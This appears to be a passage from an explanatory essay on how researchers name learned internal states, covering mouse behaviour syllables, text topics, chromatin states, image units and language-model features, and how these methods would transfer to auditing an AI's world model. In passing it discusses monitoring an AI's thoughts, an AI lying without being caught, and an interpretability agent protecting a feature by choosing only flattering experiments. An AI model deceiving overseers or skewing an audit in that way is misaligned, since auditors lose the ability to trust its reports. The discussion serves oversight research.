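Since the clips show moments when the syllable was active, the share that fits the name is an estimate of the name's recall. This share averages 77% across the 30 syllables with a count. The true recall is probably lower, because the viewers tested each name on the same clips that had suggested it. A sample of 24 clips is also too small to detect rare exceptions reliably. If a syllable were something quite different one time in a hundred, 24 randomly chosen clips would include no example of this 79% of the time.

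The clips can't measure precision, but the frequencies in the published table set an upper limit on it. Four syllables are named "turn_right_stationary", with or without a number, and syllable 27 accounts for only about a tenth of their combined occurrences. So even if no other syllable contained such turns, the name would correctly predict syllable 27 for only about one in ten stationary right turns. *Unbiased quantification of persistent postural and motor deficits following spinal cord injury* likewise has four syllables that all correspond to "forward acceleration".

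Seven of the 32 names contain the word "unclear". Dropping these syllables would discard at least two of the eight that became more or less frequent when a second mouse was present. The researchers also suspected that the left-turn syllable mixes turning with coming down from a rear because the tracking was two-dimensional. If so, its name reflects a limitation of the camera as much as the mouse's behavior.

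There is little evidence on whether different people would choose the same names. The table by Ritter and colleagues contains only one set of names. Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues (2024) report in *Keypoint-MoSeq* that human observers could easily tell the 25 syllables apart. This is weaker evidence than agreement on names, because people can agree that two sets of clips differ without agreeing on what to call either. Syllables also don't have to match the categories people already use. For *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025), people sorted the frames of 200 clips into six categories, such as walking and resting. The researchers then had to train a small extra network to translate each model's states into those categories.

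Weinreb and colleagues have better evidence that the syllables are real. They attached motion sensors to the heads of some mice, and the sensors tended to register sudden changes when the model switched syllables. This supports the boundaries between syllables but not their names. For rearing, they could also check the name. The model had learned from two-dimensional points, while a separate depth camera measured each mouse's height, which rose when it entered a rearing syllable and fell when it left.

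The same paper shows how noise can produce states. When earlier researchers ran the original MoSeq on tracked points, it produced states that switched faster than mice move. Weinreb and colleagues traced this rapid switching to tracking errors. In one five-second stretch, the mouse stayed still while its tracked points kept moving. They rebuilt the model to estimate this jitter separately, then tested it on artificial data with no distinct segments. Like the random directions in the BERT study, this control shows what the method yields when there is nothing to name. Reassuringly, the rebuilt model found no distinct syllables.

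### Names for topics in text

A topic model learns topics from a collection of documents and describes each document as a mixture of them. Each topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. A researcher typically looks at the ten or so most probable words in a topic and names it after whatever they seem to have in common.

In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues designed two tests of whether topics make sense to people. In the word-intrusion test, a person sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of one topic, and the sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another. Most people quickly pick out "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. If the five words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and one in six will be right. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder.

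The topic-intrusion test checks how the model describes documents. A person reads a document's title and first few sentences, and then sees four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the document's main topics according to the model, and the person has to find the fourth, which hardly figures in it. If the model assigns a share θ of the document to each topic, the score for one answer is

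log θ(true intruder) − log θ(topic chosen).

A correct answer scores 0. If the true intruder has a share of 0.01 and the person chooses a topic with a share of 0.20, the score is log(0.01/0.20), or about −3.0. The document's score is the average over everyone who judged it. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well, while the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, scored badly.

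The team ran both tests on three kinds of topic model with 50, 100 or 150 topics, trained on 8,447 *New York Times* articles or 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight paid workers did each task. The models that best predicted unseen text often had the topics that made least sense to people. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, for example, the correlated topic model predicted new words best, but its topics generally scored worst in the human tests. A single bad word could also cause a low score. One topic included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had placed it in the topic. Someone naming this topic from the list would probably write "legislation" and ignore "taxis".

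Neither test involves a name, but political scientists do name topics and then use them as measurements, for instance of how often senators discuss health care. In *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021) reviewed 20 articles that use topics this way, from three leading journals, and found that more than half gave only lists of words as evidence for what the topics meant. They then developed tests for the names, using 163,642 Facebook posts by US senators and a model with 100 topics.

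Members of the team separately named every topic after reading its main words and 50 typical posts. They kept 20 topics, ten on domestic policy and ten on military or foreign affairs, for which their names agreed best. Research assistants then named the same 20 from the words alone. The results show how much the posts add:

| Name after reading posts | Name from words alone |
|---|---|
| Healthcare/Reproductive Rights | Planned Parenthood |
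| Student Loan/Debt | Economy |
| Equal Pay for Women | Working Class |
| International Trade | Manufacturing |
| Air Force | Military |

The ten most probable words of the topic in the first row include "health", "care" and "medicaid", but none of the ten refers to reproduction. Another person, who saw both names in random order along with the words and posts, preferred the careful name for 19 of the 20 topics.

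Ying and colleagues tested the domestic names on paid workers in two ways. In the label-intrusion test, a worker reads a post and four names, three of which belong to the post's main topics, and picks the one that doesn't fit. In the optimal-label test, only one of the four names belongs to the post's main topic, and the worker picks the best. Each test had an easier version, in which the wrong names could come from military and foreign topics as well as domestic ones. The team ran 500 tasks for each combination of test, version and set of names, then repeated them all. The careful names did better on both tests, and the repetition gave the same ranking. Workers did much better in the easier version, so a good score is weak evidence for a name unless the wrong names come from similar topics. For example, "Economy" might well beat "Farm Bill" and "Prescription Medicine" as a name for a post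 on student loans, although it is a poor name for the topic.

*Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) dealt with part of this problem by letting people choose several names for a post or "None of the above". Asking the crowd to come up with the best name is riskier, because Ying and colleagues found that workers may choose a name that suits the post they are reading even when the topic is much broader.

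People are slow, so researchers have looked for statistics to replace them. Coherence, a popular one, measures how often a topic's main words occur together. In *Improving the TENOR of Labeling*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2024) simulated someone sorting documents with the help of each of five topic models. On a collection of newsgroup posts, the model with the lowest coherence, −0.09, gave the best results, and one with a coherence of 0.09 gave the worst. The same low-coherence model also did best in a study where 60 people each spent an hour sorting congressional bills, using one of three topic models or none.

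### Choosing how many states to learn

ChromHMM users must set the number of states to learn, and their choice often depends on whether the states can be named. *Mapping chromatin remodelling in glioblastoma identifies epigenetic regulation of key molecular pathways* compared models with 4 to 16 states, looking for a number that reproduced states biologists already knew, and chose eight. *Chromatin state architecture governs transcription factor accessibility across plant genomes* chose 26 because smaller models merged states tied to different parts of the genome and larger ones added states not tied to any particular part.

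Other teams rely more on statistics to choose the number of states. *Chromatin state dynamics during the Plasmodium falciparum intraerythrocytic development cycle* uses 11 states, because adding more mostly subdivided existing ones. In *An atlas of dynamic chromatin landscapes in mouse fetal development*, two different procedures both led to 15 states.

Experts could name nearly all the states in the published models partly because they had rejected models with states they couldn't name. Choosing a readable model is sensible for someone who wants a readable map, but it makes these successes weaker evidence for an auditor.

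Models of behaviour have a similar setting, which Ritter and colleagues adjusted until the median syllable lasted about 400 milliseconds. The states to be named also depend on how the algorithm divides movement. B-SOiD, another program that Weinreb and colleagues tested, switched states five to ten times during a single rear, while keypoint-MoSeq typically switched twice.

Text models with more topics can be harder to interpret. Ying and colleagues compared models with 10, 50, 100 and 500 topics on three intrusion tests. In the test they recommend, workers saw four sets of four words and found the intruding set nearly 85% of the time for the 100-topic model. The 500-topic model did worse than the 100-topic model on all three tests. The team had expected 500 topics to be too many for the short posts they studied, so this doesn't prove that fine-grained states are always hard to name. Much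 finer distinctions might be useful in a world model trained on far more experience.

### What a world model would lack

The most obvious difference is the number of states. In *Dynamics of collective minds in online communities* (2025), 103 people each took a word-intrusion test on 80 topics, giving about six judgements for each of 1,362 topics. At that rate, ten million nodes would need about 750,000 people just to test whether the nodes make sense.

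The systems also differ in the evidence people can use to choose names. Mazzetto and colleagues could interpret the rows of their table because biologists already knew what the columns meant. Similarly, people can name syllables from video and topics from words. In the world model that Byrnes imagines, many of a node's links would lead to other unnamed nodes. People could name nodes close to the senses or to movement from recordings of what the system saw or did, much as they name syllables. They might have to name deeper nodes partly from their neighbours, so one wrong name could lead to others.

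General knowledge would still help, because many nodes would concern ordinary things such as tyres and hubcaps, which more people understand than histone marks. Independent measurements would be harder to find. An auditor could check the name "chair" against camera images, much as Weinreb and colleagues checked rearing against height, but no second instrument measures whether the system is considering a lie. For such nodes, the auditor would depend on experiments that switch the node on or off.

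The auditor also couldn't choose the number of states. A geneticist can replace a 30-state model with a 12-state one, but an auditor has to examine the states that the system actually uses. A simpler model fitted to the same system might have states that are easier to name, but it could also merge nodes that the auditor needs to tell apart.

Finally, researchers in these fields can leave awkward states unnamed. Ritter and colleagues named only syllables that made up more than 0.5% of all occurrences. No model can have more than 200 states above that threshold, so the same rule would exclude almost all of ten million nodes. It would also exclude most or all of the 1,000 nodes that concern serious harm, unless those nodes occurred unusually often.

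## Naming states from labelled examples and existing vocabularies

An auditor can name states using inputs that people have already labelled for other purposes, instead of reading every state's examples. ImageNet, for example, holds 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The auditor runs the labelled inputs through the system, records where each state is active, measures how well that activity overlaps each label, and names the state after the label with the best overlap.

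The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU). It is the number of inputs on which the state is active and the label applies, divided by the number on which at least one of these is true. Suppose that a state is active on 1,000 image patches. The label "dog" covers 5,000 patches and shares 800 with the state, while "fur" covers 1,500 and shares 700:

- dog: 800 / (1,000 + 5,000 − 800) = 800 / 5,200 ≈ 0.15
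- fur: 700 / (1,000 + 1,500 − 700) = 700 / 1,800 ≈ 0.39

The method names the state "fur", although 80% of its activity falls on dogs. "Dog" has the higher recall (0.80 against 0.70) but a much lower precision (0.16 against 0.47), and the score depends on both:

IoU = 1 / (1/precision + 1/recall − 1)

The score can never exceed the lower of precision and recall. Even if all 1,000 active patches showed dogs, "dog" would score only 0.20 and still rank below "fur". Which name is better depends on the audit. "Fur" is better for setting an alarm, but someone reading a plan would be right more often with "dog". An auditor should therefore keep the winning name along with the precision and recall of all the leading candidates.

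Using recall alone would be worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that is active on pets. It sees six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and is active on the first three:

| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
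| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the correct name for a state is "pet", recall can't distinguish it from the overly broad "animal", and precision can't distinguish it from the overly narrow "dog" or "cat". Oikarinen and colleagues used this to design two tests for any measure of how well a name fits. A correct name's score should drop when half of its labels are deleted at random, and also when extra labels make it too broad. Only five of 18 measures passed both tests, including IoU. Perhaps the most common check is to show people the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the name fits. This amounts to measuring recall alone, which did not pass both tests.

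### Network Dissection and its successors

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed overlap matching for image-recognition networks. Most of these networks had learned from labelled photographs, but nobody had specified what their internal units should detect. The team merged several labelled collections into one, Broden, with labels for 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. A unit counted as active wherever its value was in its own top 0.5%, and the team gave it the label with the highest intersection over union (IoU) if that score was above 0.04.

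That is a low threshold, since a name with 8% precision and 8% recall would pass. It has to be low partly because of the 0.5% rule. A unit that is active on 0.5% of the image area can't score above 0.10 for a label that covers 5% of the area, however reliable the unit is. For the same reason, a colour that covers more than about an eighth of the area could never become a name.

People judged the names for a network that recognises places. They saw 15 images with each unit's most active regions highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of them. For the units that people could interpret at all, the results at the two ends of the network were:

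| Layer | Interpretable units | Names written by people, judged to fit | Names from Broden, judged to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| Fifth | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The gap is widest in the first layer, where units respond to simple colours and textures that Broden has few words for. As with the clips of mouse syllables, the percentages give little information about precision.

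In a second, more encouraging experiment, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of the fifth layer with random mixtures of them, which carry the same information, and found 80% fewer distinct concepts. By contrast, in the BERT study described earlier, people reading top examples found patterns in random directions as often as in real neurons. The two studies used different kinds of network, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that scoring against labels is less likely to mislead than looking for a pattern by eye.

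Later methods were meant to avoid the fixed list of labels. A 2020 version of Network Dissection replaced the human labels with the output of a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects in pictures. With *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), the user supplies only unlabelled pictures and any list of words. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained to score how well a text fits an image, so CLIP's mistakes carry over into the names.

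A long list of words also doesn't guarantee distinct names. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), researchers gave CLIP-Dissect the 20,000 most common English words and got only 22 different names for 64 neurons.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how many inputs such methods need. They treat naming as machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that fits a human concept, and naming searches for a human concept that fits part of a network. Standard results about learning from samples therefore apply. Suppose that the vocabulary has V names and that m inputs either activate the state or carry a given label. Then, with probability 1 − δ, every name's measured IoU lies within this distance of its true value:

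√( ln(2V/δ) / 2m )

With 1,200 names and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.05 for "fur" and 0.03 for "dog", so the ranking in the example above is safe. Extending the vocabulary to 20,000 names widens the margin for "fur" only to 0.06. Ranking names is harder for rare states. Node 4505739, the invented node from the earlier sections, was active on 100 of 10,000 inputs. The name "poison" has an IoU of 0.36 with a margin of 0.16, and "poison in food or drink" has 0.65 with a margin of 0.22. The two ranges overlap, so the bound doesn't guarantee which name is better, even with 10,000 inputs. The bound is cautious and the ranking is probably right, but most of the nodes that matter to an auditor could be rarer than this one.

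The guarantee also assumes that the inputs are drawn independently from the situations the auditor cares about. Yan and colleagues imagine a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to represent lung opacity but responds to one hospital's markings on its images. More images from the same hospital would only make the wrong name look more certain. The team proposes resampling the dataset many times and reporting a set of candidate names instead of one, to show how much a name depends on the sample.

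### Learning the experts' names

When experts have already named many states, a program can learn from those names. Libbrecht, Rodriguez and colleagues did this for chromatin states in *A unified encyclopedia of human functional DNA elements* (2019). Experts usually name these states by reading a table of marks. The team fitted a separate model to each of 164 human cell types, because different laboratories had measured different things in different cells. Each model had 13 to 32 states and its own numbering, so someone would have had to name more than 2,000 states by hand.

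The team collected 294 states that people had already named and reduced their names to eight terms, such as "promoter" and "quiescent". They marked the 26 states that fitted none of these as "unclassified". They described each state with 16 numbers covering its average marks and its position relative to genes, then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict the term from these numbers. When they held back one state at a time and predicted its term from the rest, the forest matched the expert's choice for 226 of the 294 states (77%), compared with 19% expected by chance. Nearly half of the errors involved "unclassified", and many of the others confused similar kinds of activity.

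The 77% measures agreement with experts, who may disagree with each other. Libbrecht and colleagues suspect that some mismatches come from fuzzy categories, and suggest testing this by asking several experts to name the same states. The figure may also be somewhat too high for new cell types. Several of the 14 models that supplied the examples described the same cells, so a state that the team held back often closely resembled one of the remaining states.

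A classifier also spreads any flaws in the names it learns from. Enhancers are stretches of DNA that boost a gene's activity, and geneticists had been calling regions with only one of two typical enhancer marks "weak enhancers". Readers took "weak" to describe either the evidence or the effect, and nobody had verified either. The team renamed these regions "permissive" before training. Otherwise the classifier would have applied the misleading name across all 164 cell types.

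The forest had about 33 examples for each of its nine categories, including "unclassified". At that rate, applying the method to a world model with a vocabulary of 30,000 words would require people to name about a million nodes by hand before the program could name the rest.

### Concepts missing from the vocabulary

Without "pet" on the list, the best name for the neuron in the example by Oikarinen and colleagues would be "dog", with a respectable score of 0.67. Nothing in the output would indicate that a better name is missing, because a method that picks the best match from a closed vocabulary always returns the nearest entry. The guarantee by Yan and colleagues has the same limit, since it ensures only that the chosen name is almost as good as the best one on the list.

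Wikipedia article titles form a very broad vocabulary that researchers have used to name topics in text. *Automatic Generation of Topic Labels* (Alokaili, Aletras and Stevenson, 2020) describes the standard approach, which Lau and colleagues helped to establish in 2011. A program retrieves titles that might suit a topic and ranks them by how close they are in meaning to the topic's main words. In one dataset built this way, each of 228 topics had 19 candidate titles, which people rated from 0 to 3. Only 1,156 of the 4,332 candidates averaged 2 or more, and nine topics had no candidate that did.

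Some titles that people accepted still don't identify the topic's main subject. One topic has the words "plane", "kennedy", "flight", "pilot", "search" and "passenger", and its accepted titles include "airplane" and "boeing 737". The words "kennedy" and "search" suggest that many of the articles were about a particular missing plane.

Alokaili and colleagues trained a network to write names word by word so that it wouldn't depend on a list. It gave the name "the" to a vague topic containing "mr", "mrs", "young" and "lady", and the name "and" to a topic about arteries and stents. Anyone can see that these names are useless, whereas a name chosen from a ranked list of titles would have looked reasonable.

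The obvious remedy is to allow the answer "none of these". Bau and colleagues left a unit unnamed if no label scored above 0.04, and *From Colors to Classes* (2025) adds a similar threshold to CLIP-Dissect because not every neuron has a clear name. Libbrecht and colleagues used the term "LowConfidence" when the forest gave no category more than a 25% chance or predicted "unclassified". They considered missing categories a minor problem because nearly all the states that biologists had found fitted the eight terms. Nobody could know in advance that existing terms would fit an AI's world model so well, since it may contain concepts that humans have no words for.

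A threshold filters out states that match nothing on the list, but not states that match an entry fairly well for the wrong reason. The evidence on node 4505739 pointed to "food that a person should not eat" and to a role in keeping people safe. A vocabulary of single words has no entry for that, but it does have "poison", whose IoU of 0.36 is nine times the cut-off that Bau and colleagues used. The node would be labelled "poison", and an auditor would add a protective node to the list of suspects.

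### When a name transfers correctly

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) ask what must be true of a system for names to carry over from labelled examples. They imagine a person with one knob for each human concept. Turning a knob changes that concept in the input, such as an object's colour, and the person watches the machine's states. If turning the colour knob changes only one state, and does so predictably, the person can call that state "colour".

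In the simplest case, where the human concepts can vary independently, each state that needs a name must satisfy

M = μ(G, N)

where M is the state's value, G is the value of one human concept and N is random noise unrelated to anything else. This rules out any state that mixes colour with shape, because forcing the shape to change would then alter the state even while the colour stayed fixed. The function μ must also, on average, always rise or always fall as G increases. A state could depend on size alone and still scramble it, with high values for small and large objects and low values for medium ones. Nobody could then say what a high value meant. Marconato and colleagues call a system that meets both conditions "aligned" with the person's concepts. (They use the word in this narrow sense, which has nothing to do with whether the system's goals are good.)

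Labelled photographs rarely come with knobs, because concepts such as dogs and fur tend to appear together. The patches from the first example show why this matters. Suppose that 1,200 of them show the fur of a dog, and that two different states have the following activity:

| Patches | Number | State A active | State B active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, with fur labelled | 1,200 | 600 (50%) | 700 (58%) |
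| Dog, no fur labelled | 3,800 | 200 (5%) | 100 (3%) |
| Fur of another animal | 300 | 100 (33%) | 0 (0%) |
| Neither | all the rest | 100 | 200 |

Both states are active on 1,000 patches, of which 800 show dogs and 700 show fur. Both therefore score 0.15 for "dog" and 0.39 for "fur", and the method names both "fur". But state B is never active on the fur of other animals. This difference shows only in the 300 patches in the third row, where fur appears without a dog. If a dataset contained no such patches, more data of the same kind would not help. Adding "dog fur" to the vocabulary gives state B the right name, with a score of 0.47, and leaves state A as "fur".

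A state that matches its labels perfectly can still carry information that its name doesn't mention. Marconato and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers used labels to train states for the shape and size of a small figure that was always in the centre of the picture. The researchers then moved the figure towards the corners and tried to predict its position from those states. They did better than chance, although the states weren't supposed to encode position. Marconato and colleagues call this concept leakage. An auditor who trusted the names "shape" and "size" would wrongly conclude that a plan built on these states couldn't depend on the figure's position.

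Correct names can also mislead when the concepts they refer to influence each other. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so changing the state for temperature should also change the state for colour. In one of the paper's examples, a machine has correctly named states for temperature and colour, but its model contains no link between them. A person who reads the names will wrongly expect the machine to predict that heated metal glows.

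In this framework, good alignment reduces the number of labelled examples needed. With ℓ yes-or-no concepts, an aligned system needs a number of examples roughly proportional to ℓ, because changing each concept once is enough to find its state. A system that mixes the concepts may need up to 2^ℓ examples. For 20 concepts, that means about a million examples instead of about 20. Marconato and colleagues also accept approximate alignment, and require it only for the concepts that people discuss with the machine, so an auditor looking for poison doesn't need the concept of hubcaps to be aligned.

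They also insist that alignment is always with a particular person's concepts. A doctor and a patient need different names for the same finding, and labels from a public dataset may match neither. They leave open how to collect enough labels from the right person.

### A knowledge base to match against

Byrnes has made two proposals for applying labelled knowledge to the world model of a brain-like AI. The first starts with Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that employees of Cycorp have written by hand over more than 35 years. Byrnes suggested paying the company to make it public. Cyc gives each meaning of a word its own entry, so a friend in the Quaker sense is separate from an ordinary friend. Once someone had linked the AI's nodes to Cyc's entries, they could test the links by checking whether the AI's world model matched Cyc's facts, such as that air passes through a screen door.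 Mismatches in some area would suggest that the links there were wrong. This check could catch the machine with no link between temperature and colour.

One commenter replied that existing language models could already supply much of what Cyc contains, and that the money would be better spent on them. Byrnes said he would welcome a cheaper source but doubted that an automatic method would produce unambiguous names, and had assumed that people would need to write hundreds of thousands of them. The commenter answered that models had already generated knowledge graphs from what they had learned. Another person suggested training a model on the public parts of Cyc to estimate what the rest would be worth.

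Byrnes has since come to agree with much of this. In January 2026 he called his original post badly outdated, and he now argues for building the largest possible open, human-readable world model, by whatever means. He gives the idea three stars out of five. He sees perhaps a 50% chance that future developers wouldn't use even an excellent one, or would gain little from it over a mediocre one. He also expects any match between nodes and entries to be fuzzy, with some nodes sharing an entry, some entries sharing a node, and some of each having no match.

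He is hopeful mainly because programs have learned to translate between languages without any translated texts. If parts of two world models have the same internal structure, he reasons, they probably describe the same things. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) contains a small counterexample, in which a machine's concepts, named "unum" (one) and "nulla" (none) in Latin, are translated into English. The translation is fully consistent, yet each concept means the opposite of its English partner. Detecting the swap requires more than structure, such as a test that compares the concepts directly. Far fewer swaps could go unnoticed in a large knowledge base, but two brands of tyre with nearly the same links could still be swapped.

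### Labelled video

The second proposal starts with a concept and looks for it in the system. People would watch videos and mark, second by second, where they see human flourishing or hear someone mention it. The AI would watch the same videos while a small predictor learned to guess the marks from the AI's thoughts. Byrnes expects the predictor to link most strongly to whatever in the world model stands for human flourishing, and more weakly to related ideas such as happiness and love. He has also imagined 30,000 such predictors, one for every word in a dictionary, which programmers could use for monitoring. These would give an auditor a continuous description of the AI's thoughts in words, but would not name any individual node.

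Byrnes introduced the flourishing example as "a lousy way" with more than zero chance of working, and wanted to use the predictor to reward the AI as well as to read it. A commenter objected that people would struggle to analyse the plans of an increasingly capable system. Byrnes pointed out that they would be labelling videos, not plans, but he agreed that nobody could tell whether the predictor had generalised wrongly. Another commenter warned that a system which learns "happiness" this way may fail to distinguish happy people from pictures of happy people. In Marconato and colleagues' terms, the two vary together in the videos, and someone would have to find a way to vary one without the other.

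Videos are even less suitable for finding the AI's own intentions, since they show other people deceiving each other. One reader proposed showing the AI labelled videos of itself. Byrnes's fallback is to let the AI act and have people label what it does. He calls this scary, partly because the actions could be dangerous. The labels also wouldn't separate "the AI lied" from "the AI got caught lying", because people can label only the lies they notice. To separate the two, people would have to set up situations where they already knew the truth and the AI could not tell that they did.

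## Naming states with language models

A language model can name a state in its own words after seeing some inputs on which the state was active. It needs no labelled examples, and unlike a program that picks names from a list, it is not limited to a fixed set of names. This has become the usual way to name features.

### One state through the pipeline

The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Run the system on a large body of inputs and record how active each state is on each one.
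2. For each state, select a few dozen inputs on which it was active.
3. Put them in a prompt, with marks around the parts where the state was active, and ask the naming model what those parts have in common.
4. Store the phrase or sentence that comes back.
5. Pass the name to a judge model, which uses it to predict where the state will be active on other inputs.

Take an invented feature of a language model, number 20718. Here are six of the sentences that activate it, strongest first, with the active words in bold:

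1. The aspirin in the cabinet had **expired** in March.
2. Never take antibiotics after their **use-by date**.
3. She threw out the **out-of-date** insulin.
4. My passport **ran out** a week before the flight.
5. This coupon is no longer **valid**.
6. The warranty had already **lapsed**.

The prompt begins with an explanation that a unit inside a language model is active on the marked words. The sentences follow, with an instruction to describe the pattern in one short phrase and not simply repeat the marked words. The prompt may also include a few solved examples.

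If the prompt contains only the first three sentences, a careless model might answer "medicines" and a more careful one "expired medicines". With all six, it might answer "something past the date until which it was safe or valid". Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 test sentences activate the feature:

| Name | Sentences that fit | Of these, active | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medicines | 360 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
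| expired medicines | 100 | 88 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| something past the date until which it was safe or valid | 230 | 184 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The name "Expired medicines" has the highest precision and would satisfy anyone who had read only the strongest examples. But an auditor searching for features related to lapsed safety certificates would not find this one.

### From GPT-2's neurons to millions of features

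OpenAI researchers Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced this pipeline in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 name all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. GPT-4 received each text as a column of words with the neuron's activity beside each word. Most of the names predicted the neurons' activity poorly. Either GPT-4 had missed the patterns, or many of the neurons had no single pattern.

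Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, working with the non-profit EleutherAI, adapted the method to sparse autoencoders in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). Their open-source pipeline, now called Delphi, puts symbols around the active words instead of a number beside each one. They found features much easier to interpret than neurons, even when they considered only the most active neurons at each point in the text. This suggests that the poor names of 2023 were at least partly due to the neurons.

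EleutherAI's early experiments also found the "expired medicines" problem in real features. Names based only on the strongest examples were too narrow, while names based on examples from the whole range of activity also fit weaker inputs. The researchers suspected that using the whole range could make names worse in small dictionaries, where a broad feature's weaker examples may be too varied for the naming model to find a pattern.

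EleutherAI's researchers tried giving the naming model exact activity values, worked examples of step-by-step reasoning and the words that each feature promotes, but this extra evidence helped less than they had hoped. On average the names did not improve significantly, and the model often focused on irrelevant details and produced vague names. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did see a gain from adding output evidence, though with other models and tests. Output evidence is essential for some features. One of EleutherAI's features was active on a jumble of unrelated words, and the naming model could not find a suitable name until it received the list of promoted words, which showed that the feature makes gendered pronouns more likely.

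Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. A neuron in a feed-forward layer adds one fixed list of numbers to the model's activity, scaled by how active the neuron is, and they report that this list rarely combines two unrelated concepts. They therefore select neurons by what each one adds as well as by the passages that activate it. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If Shone and Dunlap are right, auditors would not need a second network, and GPT-4 may have written many poor names for neurons in 2023 because it was shown only what activated each one.

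The pipeline can still involve a lot of manual work. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) used it to find kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. Tjuatja and Neubig trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features on words in context and the probability each model gave those words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read up to 50 of the strongest examples for each feature that showed a clear difference between the models, and named the feature only if it judged that the examples formed a coherent group. In a second round, it could keep the name, replace it or reject the feature. Finally, Tjuatja and Neubig rewrote slightly inaccurate names themselves and threw out features whose names described fewer than ten of the examples.

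The surviving names can be very specific, such as the conditional "were" in "if you were". The second round can catch errors caused by careless reading but not those caused by a narrow choice of examples, because the model again sees only examples chosen for strong activity.

### Naming by experiment

Settling some doubts about a feature's name requires testing new sentences rather than rereading a fixed set of examples. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) built SAGE, an agent that proposes names for a feature, tests them against the feature's activity and revises them. For feature 20718, such an agent might suspect that the phrase "ran out" matters more than the idea of a date. It could run "The shop ran out of aspirin" and "The aspirin was best before March" through the model and find the feature active only on the second. An agent can write and test hundreds of such sentences in a row.

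The agent has to be able to run the system on inputs it creates, which is simple when the inputs are text. For a world model that learned from a camera and a robot body, the agent would need a simulator realistic enough to activate the same nodes as real inputs. Even then, a node for deceiving an overseer might be active only in situations that nobody can stage convincingly. The auditor also has to trust the agent, because the agent could protect a feature by running only experiments that make the feature look harmless.

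### Putting a feature directly into words

A language model turns its own internal activity into words every time it writes. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, used this ability to name features without showing the naming model any examples. As described earlier, a feature adds a fixed list of numbers, v, to the model's activity. The researchers take a model, give it a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation, and add v to its activity partway through:

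h′ = h + α n v / ‖v‖

Here h is the activity at one word of a chosen part of the prompt, ‖v‖ is the length of v, and n is the average length of h over that part. With the usual setting of α = 0.2, the added vector is about a fifth as long as the activity it is added to. The later layers then process the result, and the model writes a name.

An ordinary model is very bad at this, so Meng and colleagues trained it on features that already had names. They took the names from Neuronpedia, a public library where language models have named features from their strongest examples. A judge model kept only specific names that the examples consistently supported. Training changed only the part of the model after the point where v enters. The researchers then had a judge model compare the new names with Neuronpedia's, for features that the model had not met in training. The table gives the percentage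 that agreed for their best version, based on Google's Gemma 3 27B:

| Named features used in training | 1,000 features, ordinary filter | 1,000 features, strict filter | 200 low-numbered features, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,500 | 36.4 | 41.3 | 74.0 |
| 12,000 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 80.5 |
| 48,000 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |

The low-numbered features did best. A state's number usually carries no meaning, but the training method for these dictionaries gives priority to the first features. Smaller models did much worse. A version with one billion parameters, trained on its own features, agreed with at most 35.5% of the names in any test set. At every model size, names for features in later layers were generally less accurate.

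These percentages measure how well the model imitates Neuronpedia, whose names may be wrong. Meng and colleagues show a feature that Neuronpedia calls "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and their model calls "forever". The feature's strongest examples all contain the word "forever", so the model's name is better, but the disagreement still lowers its score. Meng and colleagues chose this example themselves, and it doesn't show how often their model improves on Neuronpedia's names. The filter also removed features whose examples had no clear pattern. A method that needs no examples would be most useful for those features, but nobody knows how well this one works on them.

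The model can also describe two features at once. When the features "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" were added together, it wrote "love of coffee". An auditor could not rely on this method to turn all the active nodes of a plan into a sentence, because addition ignores how the nodes are connected. The nodes "poison", "child", "cupboard" and "lock" would have the same sum in a safe plan and a dangerous one.

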